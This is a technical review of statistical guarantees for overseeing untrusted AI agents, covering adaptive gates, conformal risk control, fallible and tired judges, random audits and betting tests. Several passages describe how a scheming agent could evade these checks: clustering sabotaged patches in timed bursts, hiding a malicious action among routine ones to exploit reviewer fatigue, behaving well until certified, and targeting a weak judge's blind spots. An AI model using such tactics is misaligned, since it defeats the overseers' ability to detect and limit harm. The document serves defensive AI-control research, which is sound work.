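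The experiment used only four short paths, and its definition of harm seems to include animals that appear in a cell while the agent is waiting there. If so, the fallback was not always harmless, and the theorem's conditions did not strictly hold. The comparison is still useful evidence that adjustment can make the violation rate more predictable, but it is weak evidence that adjustment reduces the amount of harm.

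### What the scorers contribute

The quality of the scorers affects the bound only through λ̄. Scorers that gave random marks would also satisfy the bound, as long as no other candidate received the same set of marks as the fallback. A violation rate close to the target is therefore not evidence that the scorers can recognise harm.

The system could even meet the target without any scorers, by taking the fallback 19 times out of 20 and letting the agent do whatever it liked on the twentieth. Its violation rate would be at most 5% at the end of every block of 20. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trick in forecasting and calls it "cheating". A forecaster can reach 95% coverage by answering "anything is possible" 95% of the time and giving an empty range otherwise. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly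 Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) suggests ruling out such methods by also requiring low regret, which means doing almost as well as the best fixed setting in hindsight. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a method can meet the target without having low regret, and vice versa. In one of their simulations, the average error of the predictions shrank towards zero, although a single constant prediction would have been more accurate throughout.

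Good scorers make the system more useful. Suppose the agent hides a vulnerability in half of its thorough patches and the other half are harmless. If the marks contain no information, half of the thorough patches the system submits will be harmful, so it can submit them for only about 10% of issues while keeping the violation rate at 5%. With scorers that recognised the vulnerability, the system could submit all the harmless thorough patches, covering 50% of issues.

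A simulation of stock trading by Lekeufack and colleagues shows this difference. The trader used predictions of the next price movement and had a limit on its yearly losses. It kept to the limit even with predictions slightly worse than random guesses, but it earned high returns only with better ones. The theory covers the losses, and Lekeufack and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't guarantee utility.

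Good scorers also make the system reach the target sooner. If random scorers give marks in steps of 0.1, some harmful patch may differ from the fallback by a total of only 0.1. For a patch with a utility advantage of 0.75, λ̄ is then at least 7.5 instead of 1.75, and the number of extra violations in the bound rises from 6.83 to 26. The guaranteed excess falls to one percentage point after about 680 actions with the original scorers and after 2,600 with the random ones. In a deployment of a few hundred actions, the guarantee is therefore useful with the original scorers but very loose with the random ones.

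### How the harm is spread

A limit on the average allows violations to cluster. The agent that made both larger patches harmful got seven of them through in a row. After the seventh violation λ is 1.995, and 133 harmless actions bring it back to zero, so the agent can then insert seven more vulnerabilities in a row. Seven violations in every 140 actions is exactly 5%, so an agent that repeated this cycle would stay within the bound indefinitely, and it could save each burst for the week when it would do the most damage.

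In the robot tests by Lekeufack and colleagues, a simulated robot also met its average target but still hit a pedestrian. It had to cross a busy area among recorded pedestrians while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest step size they tried, it averaged 3.3 metres but ran into someone. With larger step sizes, it crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds. A robot that always kept well away from people never reached its goal. These results all come from one video, so the times matter less than the collision.

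Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the problem "error cancellations", because strict compliance in one round offsets a violation in another. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, propose a rule that avoids it. Suppose the expected rate of harm alternates between 2% and 8%. The average meets a 5% limit, but the system exceeds that limit half the time. Their measure adds up only the excesses, so rounds under the limit can't offset them.

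To keep that sum small, Pandit and colleagues choose a new weight on harm in every round. They pick the smallest weight that keeps *predicted* harm within the limit, rather than setting it from a running total of past results. In simulations of a small drone and a building's climate control, the total excess was 6 to 9 times lower than with two kinds of running-total rule, and performance was similar or better. However, their theory requires a model that can learn to predict each option's harm from the available information. That is reasonable for a drone, but much less so for an agent trying to make its harmful patches look harmless. The update rule in Calibrated Collective Oversight needs no such model, which makes it more suitable for an untrusted agent even though its guarantee is weaker. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi (2026) also rejects long-run averages and builds a certificate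 that is valid at every round.

Clustering matters most when a single violation can be disastrous. If every violation counts as a loss of 1, deleting a company's customer database has the same effect on λ as adding a minor bug. Designers could keep the loss of 1 for disasters and give minor bugs a loss of 0.01, but any loss below α lowers the strictness, so with α set to 5% the system would become more permissive after each minor bug. After a disaster, 19 harmless actions would still be enough to return the strictness to its earlier level.

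Lowering the target α doesn't solve this, because the early violations depend mainly on λ̄, λ₀ and η. Even with α set to zero, an agent whose larger patches are all harmful would get six of them accepted from the initial setting before the system reached the fallback. The rule adjusts only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the first violation destroys the backups. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

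## When harm is seen late, rarely or by a fallible judge

The update rule requires feedback after every action on whether that action did harm. Overman and Bayati could provide this in their software test because they knew which patches they had told the agent to sabotage. An ordinary user lacks this knowledge and may discover a vulnerability months later or never, and a reviewer may read the code and see nothing wrong. Overman and Bayati extend their bound to late and noisy observations, but acknowledge that true losses are often observed only occasionally or through a judge that makes mistakes.

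### Late reports

Suppose every loss becomes known at most D actions after the action that caused it, and the system updates the strictness λ whenever a report comes in. The bound then allows D more violations:

violation rate ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1) / (t + 1)

While a report is on its way, the agent can take up to D more actions at the old strictness, and each may do harm. The system adjusts once the report arrives, so the delay adds at most D violations in total, and its effect on the violation rate shrinks as the agent takes more actions. With the settings used earlier, the bound allowed 6.83 violations above the target. If D is 50, it allows 56.83, which puts the rate at most 5.7 percentage points above the target after 1,000 actions and 1.1 after 5,000.

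D is measured in actions, so the same delay in days is worse for a faster agent. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each review takes a week, D is 1,400, and the violation rate can still be 14 percentage points above the target after 10,000 actions.

Designers could limit this by making the system take the fallback whenever, say, ten actions are awaiting a verdict. The proof counts only the potentially harmful actions whose results are still unknown, so 10 would replace D + 1 in the bound however slow the reviews are. But the agent would have to wait for its reviewers, and if each review took a week, it could take only about ten non-fallback actions a week.

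Neither approach helps with harm that nobody ever discovers, if the system eventually records those actions as harmless.

### Random errors

Overman and Bayati also consider observations that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. They assume that the errors average zero for any given action, whatever has happened before, and that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the violation rate at any chosen time then exceeds the original bound by at most:

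σ √(2 log(1/δ) / (t + 1))

If σ is 0.2 and δ is 5%, this is 2.8 percentage points after 300 actions, 1.5 after 1,000 and 0.5 after 10,000.

A yes-or-no judge cannot meet the assumption unless it is perfect, because its mistakes on harmful actions always make the loss look too low and its mistakes on harmless ones always make it look too high. If errors need not average zero, the bound gains a permanent term equal to the largest possible error. That error is 1 for a judge that can mistake a harmful action for a harmless one, so the bound guarantees nothing.

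### Systematic errors

We can say more if we know how often the judge is wrong. Let v be the true violation rate, m the share of violations that the judge misses and f the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. The record then shows:

recorded rate = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f

The update rule keeps the recorded rate near α if the agent proposes enough harm. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives:

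v = (α − f) / (1 − m − f)

| Violations missed | False alarms | Recorded rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 5% | 7.1% |
| 30% | 2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 86.4% | 0% | 5% | 37% |

If a judge misses 30% of violations, a 5% target allows a true violation rate of 7.1%, and the excess can't be detected from the record. The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers failed to stop dangerous commands. The comparison is loose because the testers were approving commands before they ran, but it shows that a clean record can be weak evidence that no violations occurred.

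False alarms lower the true violation rate but also reduce useful work. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions would record a 5% violation rate for a perfectly honest agent. If the false-alarm rate is higher than that, the system keeps getting stricter until it takes the fallback every time.

If m and f are known, the user can correct for them by changing the target for the recorded rate. If a judge misses 30% of harmful cases and raises no false alarms, a user who wants a true rate of 5% should set the target at 3.5%. Epidemiologists have used the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals and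 a way to allocate human labels that shortens them.

The correction is unstable for weak judges because it divides by 1 − m − f. If a judge misses 60% of violations (m = 0.6) and wrongly flags 20% of harmless actions (f = 0.2), the divisor is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this instability also makes it risky to reuse a judge's error rates from one model on another. An overseer should therefore measure the judge's error rates again when the agent changes.

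The measurements also have to come from actions that passed the gate. The scorers have already blocked much of the harm they recognise, so a judge with similar blind spots will miss a larger share of the remaining harm than it would if nothing had been blocked.

Training the agent can also raise m. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI systems that do safety research. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 10 in every 100 of an agent's patches are harmful and the judge catches seven of them. If training removes six of those seven, the recorded rate of harm falls from 7% to 1%, but the true rate falls only from 10% to 4%. The judge now misses three of the four remaining harmful patches, so m has risen from 30%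 to 75%. Correcting the recorded rate with the old m would put the true rate at 1.4%.

### Random audits

An overseer can estimate m and f by thoroughly checking a random sample of actions, which has to include some that the judge passed. Suppose the true violation rate is 7.1% and the judge misses 30% of violations but raises no false alarms. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags 500 and misses 214. An overseer who checked only the flagged actions would find no errors, because all the missed violations are among the actions the judge passed.

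In this example, the corrected rate is more sensitive to the false-alarm rate f than to the miss rate m. Raising f from 0% to 1% lowers the corrected rate from 7.1% to 5.8%, while raising m from 30% to 31% raises it by only 0.1 points. The false-alarm rate is also easier to estimate, because harmless actions are plentiful. An audit of 200 actions would contain only about 14 violations, so the estimate of m would have a standard error of 12 points. Moving m by one standard error in either direction would give a corrected rate of about 6.1% to 8.6%.

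The system could also ignore the judge and update λ only after audited actions. If the agent can't predict which actions the overseer will audit, the expected violation rate still has a bound, but the number of extra violations it allows is divided by the share of actions audited. With a 10% audit, that number rises from 6.83 to 68.3. The agent that sabotaged both larger patches would get about 70 sabotaged patches through at the start instead of seven, because audits must still catch seven violations before the system reaches the fallback. The expected rate could be 6.8 percentage points above the target after 1,000 actions and 0.7 points above after 10,000.

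A third option uses the judge for every action and the audits to correct it. If the overseer audits a random share p of actions, the system can use the judge's verdict alone for the rest, and for audited actions:

corrected loss = judge's verdict + (audit result − judge's verdict) / p

When 10% of actions are audited, each violation that the judge missed and an audit finds counts as a loss of 10, to make up for the roughly nine others that go unaudited. The corrected losses are then right on average, however biased the judge is. This turns systematic error into random error, so Overman and Bayati's noise bound applies. But the random errors are very large. With σ at 5, the extra term is 39 percentage points after 1,000 actions and still 3.9 after 100,000.

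The bound is pessimistic here because it allows for the possibility that the judge might have been wrong about every action. If the true rate of harm is 5% and the judge misses 30% of harmful actions, the average of 1,000 corrected losses is typically off by about 1.2 percentage points. Scaling up the audited losses in the same way without the judge would give an error of about 2.1 points.

### How much a cheap judge can save

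The same idea can estimate a violation rate from a few human labels and many model labels. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the unaudited actions + (auditors' rate − judge's rate) on the audited ones

Suppose the judge flags 5% of 10,000 unaudited actions. In a separate audit of 200 actions, people find 12 violations (6%) and the judge flags 8 (4%). Adding this gap of 2 percentage points to the judge's 5% gives an estimate of 7%. The estimate is higher than the auditors' 6% because the audited sample seems to have contained slightly less harm than usual.

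Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many human labels such methods can save. When the judge is poor, the basic estimate can be worse than the audit alone, but giving the judge's part a suitable weight prevents this. They proved that for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method that uses the same data can beat the weighted version. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, it multiplies the value of each human label by at most:

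1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The table below shows the formula's results for 200 audits of an agent with a true violation rate of 5%, when the judges miss 30% of violations.

| False alarms | Actions the judge gets wrong | 200 audits are worth at most | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 200 | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 6.3% | 270 | 1.3 points |
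| 2% | 3.4% | 350 | 1.2 points |
| 0% | 1.5% | 640 | 0.9 points |

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that if a judge is right at least half of the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of each human label. When the judge is looking for an agent's violations, the second condition means that it makes at least as many mistakes as the agent commits violations, as in the row with 5% false alarms. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could at best quadruple the value.

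The condition is easily met when harm is rare. If an agent does harm 1% of the time, a judge has to be right on more than 99% of actions for the limit not to apply. High accuracy is also weak evidence that a judge is useful, because a judge that approved every action would be right 99% of the time and save no labels.

In experiments, the reduction in human labels needed was usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues used leading models of 2023 and 2024 as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chat responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the value of a human label more than doubled only when a flagship model judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. The value less than doubled even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

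An overseer should not compare two agents on a fallible judge's uncorrected verdicts. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the overseer picks cases to label at random and that judging is about as hard as the task itself. It is less limiting where checking is much easier than doing, such as when a test suite can reveal the harm. Labeling more of the cases where the judge is unsure may also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely got past a factor of two for strong models.

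The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) accepts a small bias to reduce random error. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to the range that the human labels make plausible. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that treated cases separately by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, roughly the effect of 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If the assumed error rates are slightly wrong, the bias remains as labels accumulate, so the unconstrained method eventually does better.

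### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes nobody can supply the true label. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgements that only rule out an answer.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own expert. The overseer picks an expert at random and asks only whether that expert's answer is the right one. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no rules out one answer. Let q be the share of the ruled-out cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out answer. A correct AI always avoids it, and a wrong one avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). With A as the AI's accuracy:

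q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), so A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If there are four answers and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

These labels contain much less information than ordinary ones. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A of them, or 3.9 in this example and 71 with 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%. The formula also multiplies any error in q by K − 1, which magnifies the effect of the experts' mistakes.

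Yin and colleagues tested the method on exam questions, medical abstracts and Japanese financial reports. On the financial reports, which covered 16 industries, the standard error was 16.5 percentage points with ruled-out answers alone, 7.1 with a smaller number of ordinary labels, and 6.5 with both. On the medical abstracts, using both reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73. The experimenters generated the labels from known answers, without experts, so the tests confirm the statistics but provide little evidence of how reliably real specialists rule out answers.

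The method suits oversight questions with several possible answers, such as which component of a service caused a failure. Engineers who each know one component can say that the fault isn't in theirs, and their answers help measure how often the agent's diagnosis is right. The method is less suited to judging whether a patch is harmful. That question has only two answers, so ruling one out is as hard as answering it, and a specialist who finds nothing wrong in one area has not shown that the patch is safe in others.

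### Tired reviewers

All of these corrections depend on careful human judgements, and asking for more of them can make each one less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect for a gate that sends risky actions to a person. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, after which reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

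| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the gate sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, an attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the attacker used 50 routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a gate that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. Against a gate that sent 26%, the attack didn't succeed until the attacker used about 100 routine actions.

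The evidence is thin. The dataset has only 125 actions, which Turan chose to be difficult and labelled alone. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from it. Anthropic's paid testers got worse over a session, which supports the general idea of fatigue, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so it is far too optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes.

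Turan also had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. If every action not marked safe is a violation, the violation rate is 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 64% by the cautious reviewer's. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a target violation rate of 5% means little until the user has decided what counts as harm.

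Fatigue is a reason to audit a random sample of actions instead of checking them all. Suppose a reviewer has to judge the results of 250 actions a day and tires after 25, in the way Turan's model describes. If the reviewer checked all 250, they would catch only 34% of violations, so a recorded rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 15%. Checking a random 25 would keep the long-run violation rate at the 5% target, but detecting an agent that had started to do harm would take about ten times as many actions.

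## Guarantees other than a long-run average

The update rule limits the average harm over the long run, even if the agent is dishonest. But a user may care more about the next action, the record at every moment, or one dangerous kind of action. Other methods offer guarantees about these, but they need stronger assumptions about the agent or hold back more of its work.

### Conformal risk control

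Conformal risk control sets the strictness once, using past cases with known outcomes. Suppose an overseer has n labelled cases and can work out the loss that each would have produced at any strictness λ. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the lowest λ for which:

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on case i at strictness λ. The extra 1 accounts for the next case, whose loss is unknown and could be as high as 1. With 199 past cases and a target of 5%, the chosen setting can have at most nine violations, because (9 + 1) / 200 = 5%. With fewer than 19 cases, the result is above 5% even with no violations, so the system has to use its strictest setting.

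The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. An overseer who could also see the next case could pick the lowest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling past and future cases would not change their statistics, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ is at most α. The real rule uses a loss of 1 for the next case, so it never picks a lower λ than this overseer would, and a stricter setting cannot increase the loss.

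This guarantee is an average over many possible sets of past cases, so an overseer with only one set may get an error rate above the target. In one test, a model outlined growths in images of the gut, and the target was to miss at most 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

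The proof also assumes that raising the strictness never increases harm. The rule U − λΔ can break this assumption, for instance when only the medium patch contains a vulnerability. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They fix this by giving each setting the worst loss found at that setting or any stricter one. In this example, the case would count as harmful at every strictness below 1.75, although the thorough patch is fine. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) weakens the assumption, requiring only that the procedure be stable when one case is left out.

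A simpler solution is a gate that carries out an action if its score clears a threshold and otherwise takes the fallback. Raising the threshold can then only replace actions with the fallback, which is assumed to be harmless.

### How a gate changes the cases it sees

Exchangeability is a harder assumption to satisfy. An agent with bad aims could behave well while the overseer collects labelled cases and behave differently afterwards. Even with an honest agent, a gate can break the assumption because its decisions affect which cases come next.

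Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured this effect on simulated robot arms. Their controller gave a model four wordings of the same instruction and measured how much the resulting movements differed. They chose an alarm threshold so that the disagreement would exceed it at no more than 10% of checks in successful runs. On ordinary runs with a fixed schedule of checks, the alarm rate was 15.6%, perhaps because the threshold came from other tasks in the same collection. When the controller used the disagreement to decide how soon to check again, the rate rose to 33.3%.

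The controller checked more often when disagreement was high, so more of its checks fell in the situations most likely to trigger an alarm. For example, a controller that checks four times as often during the most uncertain 10% of a run makes about 31% of its checks in that part. The alarm rate rose within every task, so a different mix of tasks can't explain the increase. A threshold taken from a different collection of tasks did even worse, with alarms at 39% of checks.

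Li and colleagues claim the 10% rate only for a version that checks on a fixed schedule, regardless of the disagreement. The 15.6% rate on ordinary runs suggests that a fixed schedule isn't enough if the tasks also differ.

A gate on a coding agent has a similar problem. After Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually tries another approach. Those second attempts would be rare or absent in labelled cases collected without a gate, and they may be riskier than ordinary commands.

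*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such changes by reweighting past cases. Suppose a trusted older version of an agent deletes files in 1% of cases and a new version does so in 5%. Each past deletion then counts five times in the estimate of the new version's harm. The method caps this ratio and looks for the highest cap at which the estimated harm stays within the target. Every lower cap must also meet the target, because choosing the highest cap that looks safe, without checking the lower ones, favours caps whose harm the data understate.

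This approach requires knowing the probability of each action under both versions, and it assumes that the same action in the same situation still has the same effects. An action that the older version never took stays blocked however high the cap is set, which is safe but prevents the new version from using new skills.

The guarantee is again an average over possible sets of past data. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the risk of the chosen setting below the target with high probability in each round. They add a safety margin that covers the largest underestimate of risk across the candidate settings. They also approximate the weights, because computing them exactly means going through every possible order of the cases, and 20 cases have about 2.4 quintillion. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds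 and still requires a known safe fallback.

### Guarantees that hold at every moment

An overseer who checks the record after every action and stops at the first good result will certify unsafe agents too often if the test assumes a fixed number of cases. Betting methods solve this problem. The overseer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the agent does harm at least 5% of the time. After each action:

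wealth ← wealth × (1 + b(α − ℓ))

Here b is the size of the bet. With b = 1 and α = 5%, a harmless action multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.05. If the harm rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, so the overseer can't expect to gain. If the rate is higher, the overseer loses on average.

Under Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. After 62 harmless actions in a row, the wealth is 20.6, so the overseer can reject a harm rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. A test with the number of actions fixed in advance would need 59, so the option to check after every action requires only three more.

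A harmful action cancels about 61 harmless ones when b is 1, which is too severe for an agent that makes occasional mistakes. If the true harm rate is 2%, the wealth tends to shrink, and the overseer may never certify the agent. With b at 0.63, certification typically takes about 250 actions.

Khosravi and Huo's method, Conformal Selective Acting, adjusts the bet using past results. Their main example is a hospital's question-answering model that keeps learning while in use. At most 5% of the answers it releases may fail a rule-based check, such as one on drug dosages. The method tracks a separate wealth for each of 15 confidence thresholds and uses the most permissive one it has certified. Testing 15 thresholds at once raises the required wealth from 20 to about 490, and the method also limits b to about 0.53. Certifying a threshold therefore takes at least 239 harmless answers instead of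 62.

In 480 simulated runs on eight sets of specialist questions, the new method always kept the failure rate among released answers within the target. It released 29% to 72% of the answers at the main settings, which had targets from 5% to 25%. Ordinary conformal risk control also stayed within the target in all 480 runs, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 settings. Khosravi and Huo also tested 16 deliberately difficult orderings of the questions. The new method stayed within its targets in all of them but released nothing in nine, although the abstract describes it as "non-refusing" in every test.

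This guarantee offers limited protection against a dishonest agent, because rejecting the claim that the harm rate was always at least 5% doesn't show that the next action is safe. An agent could behave well for 239 actions and then start doing harm. Khosravi and Huo's theorem rules this out by assuming that certified thresholds stay safe apart from limited drift. The long-run bound doesn't need this assumption.

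The method also requires knowing whether withheld answers would have failed, because it could never certify its first threshold without that information. A rule can check a withheld answer, but it may be impossible to tell what a blocked command would have done. Khosravi and Huo tested the method only with checks that always give the same verdict on the same answer, and they leave fallible judges to future work.

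Betting can also help an overseer decide when to interrupt a single run. *E-valuator* (2025) does this with the scores a checker gives after each step. The wealth is the probability of the observed scores in failing runs divided by their probability in successful ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that raising an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α keeps the chance of ever interrupting a successful run at or below α. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20, so three independent scores that are each three times as likely in failing runs as in successful ones raise an alarm, because their combined ratio is 27. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, and it assumes the two sets of probabilities are known.

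### Separate limits for different kinds of action

A system can meet an overall limit on harm and still have a high rate of harm in a rare category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that read emails and web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. When such an agent sends a message or makes a payment, it fills in several fields. Untrusted text may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient or the account that receives a payment.

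If a category makes up a share p of all fields, and the overall violation rate is at most α, the rate within the category can be as high as α / p. Fields that name a recipient or other target made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of them. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the overall rate was 2.9%, yet the system let through every target field that an attack had changed.

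Rahman and colleagues apply conformal risk control separately to each category, giving each its own threshold and limit. With a limit of 1% for target fields, violation rates were between 0% and 0.3% across six language models. The system also blocked much more legitimate work than methods with a single threshold. Its utility score was between 9% and 15%, while the single-threshold methods scored up to 43% but had violation rates as high as 21%. The comparison used a score computed with access to the attacker's intended text, so a deployed system would probably do worse.

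Setting a separate limit for each category also requires enough labelled cases in every category. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled cases, but the tests had no more than 22 fields containing credentials, such as passwords, for any model. Rahman and colleagues combine categories with too few cases with others, which brings back some of the averaging they wanted to avoid.

An overseer could apply the same idea to an agent's actions, with separate limits for editing files, making payments and deleting data. Harmless edits would then no longer offset harmful deletions.

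### Passing difficult cases to a stronger judge

Another way to use weak scorers is to trust them only when they are confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used three models to choose the better of two chat responses or summaries. The smallest, Mistral 7B, judged first. If it was not confident enough, the case went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 was not confident enough either, to GPT-4. If none of them was confident enough, the system gave no verdict.

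To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues showed each judge examples of the choices that different people had made, and asked it to judge the new case as each person would. Confidence was high when the simulated people agreed. The researchers then used 500 labelled cases to set the thresholds, starting with the strictest and lowering it for as long as an upper estimate of the disagreement with people stayed within the target.

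On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the three-model system gave a verdict on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits, consistent with the guaranteed 90%. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgements. When Jung and colleagues instead chose a threshold for GPT-4 that met the target on the labelled cases, without a margin for chance, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of splits.

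A system without GPT-4 also met a lower target of 80% in 91% of splits. It covered 68% of cases at about an eighth of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. This is encouraging for overseers with only weak models, but the remaining 32% would still need a person, a stronger trusted judge or the fallback.

The guarantee held when the labelled cases and the test cases came from different chatbots, but none of those chatbots was trying to deceive the judges. If an agent learns what makes the smallest judge confidently wrong, the cases that exploit this never reach a stronger judge. The guarantee is also about agreement with people, who may miss the harm.

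### When no threshold can meet the target

Some targets are impossible to meet without holding back much of the agent's work. Suppose a share μ of an agent's proposals are harmful, and the system carries out a share p of all proposals. If at most a fraction α of the executed ones may be harmful, they contain at most αp of the harm. The rejected proposals can contain at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives:

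share rejected ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) uses this limit to check whether a target is feasible before choosing a method. If 20% of an agent's patches are harmful and the target is at most 5% among accepted patches, the system must reject at least 15.8% of all patches. It can reach that minimum only if every patch it rejects is harmful. If the scores are unrelated to harm, the system has to reject everything to meet the target.

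The long-run bound avoids this limit because its average includes the fallback actions. The agent that sabotaged both larger patches got one harmful patch through in every 20 actions, and the other 19 were fallbacks. Harmful patches were therefore 5% of all actions but 100% of the non-fallback patches the system accepted. A guarantee about those patches alone would require taking the fallback every time, so it matters which actions a guarantee averages over.

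Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. At strict targets, Kotte certified 51 of them with the simplest statistical bound and 80 with a betting method. When Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another with a higher error rate, a fixed threshold exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases.

A threshold that adapted after each outcome failed in the same 14 cases at every step size tested. This result may not apply to adaptive thresholds in general, because the formula printed in the paper, which could be a misprint, makes the system more permissive after an error. A betting method with full feedback certified none of the 16 cases, which was the safer result.

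An overseer can sometimes do better by looking for more evidence before accepting or rejecting an action. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) considers an agent that wants to delete a folder it remembers as temporary, although the folder may since have become shared. The system lists the plausible situations and acts only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise it runs a quick check, such as looking up who owns the folder.

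If the list omits the true situation with probability β, and the later filtering wrongly removes it with probability at most α, the chance of an unsafe action is at most α + β. In a simulation, the system acted unsafely 2.6% of the time, compared with 41.2% for a system that relied on the most plausible situation. The main simulation always put the true situation on the initial list, so β was zero. In practice, β could be large, especially if a dishonest agent helps write the list.

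### Rare disasters

None of these methods can show from a small number of cases that a disaster is very unlikely. If disasters happen at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To reject a rate of r or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which takes about 3 / r cases without a disaster. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 cases.

The table shows the minimum number of harmless cases each guarantee requires. The betting figures are for a single threshold with b = 1.

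| Guarantee | Main assumption | Target of 5% | Target of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm on the next case | Exchangeable cases | 19 | 9,999 |
| The same, for each category | Exchangeable cases within each category | 19 per category | 9,999 per category |
| 95% confidence, number of cases fixed in advance | Independent cases from the same source | 59 | 29,956 |
| 95% confidence, checked at any time | The agent does not become more harmful later | 62 | 29,959 |

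The long-run bound needs no harmless cases in advance, but it allows some harm before the system adjusts.

At 200 actions a day, collecting 30,000 cases takes 150 days, and every case needs a reliable label. A single disaster during that time raises the number required to about 47,400. If the concern is deletions, and only one action in 1,000 is a deletion, collecting 30,000 deletions takes 30 million actions.

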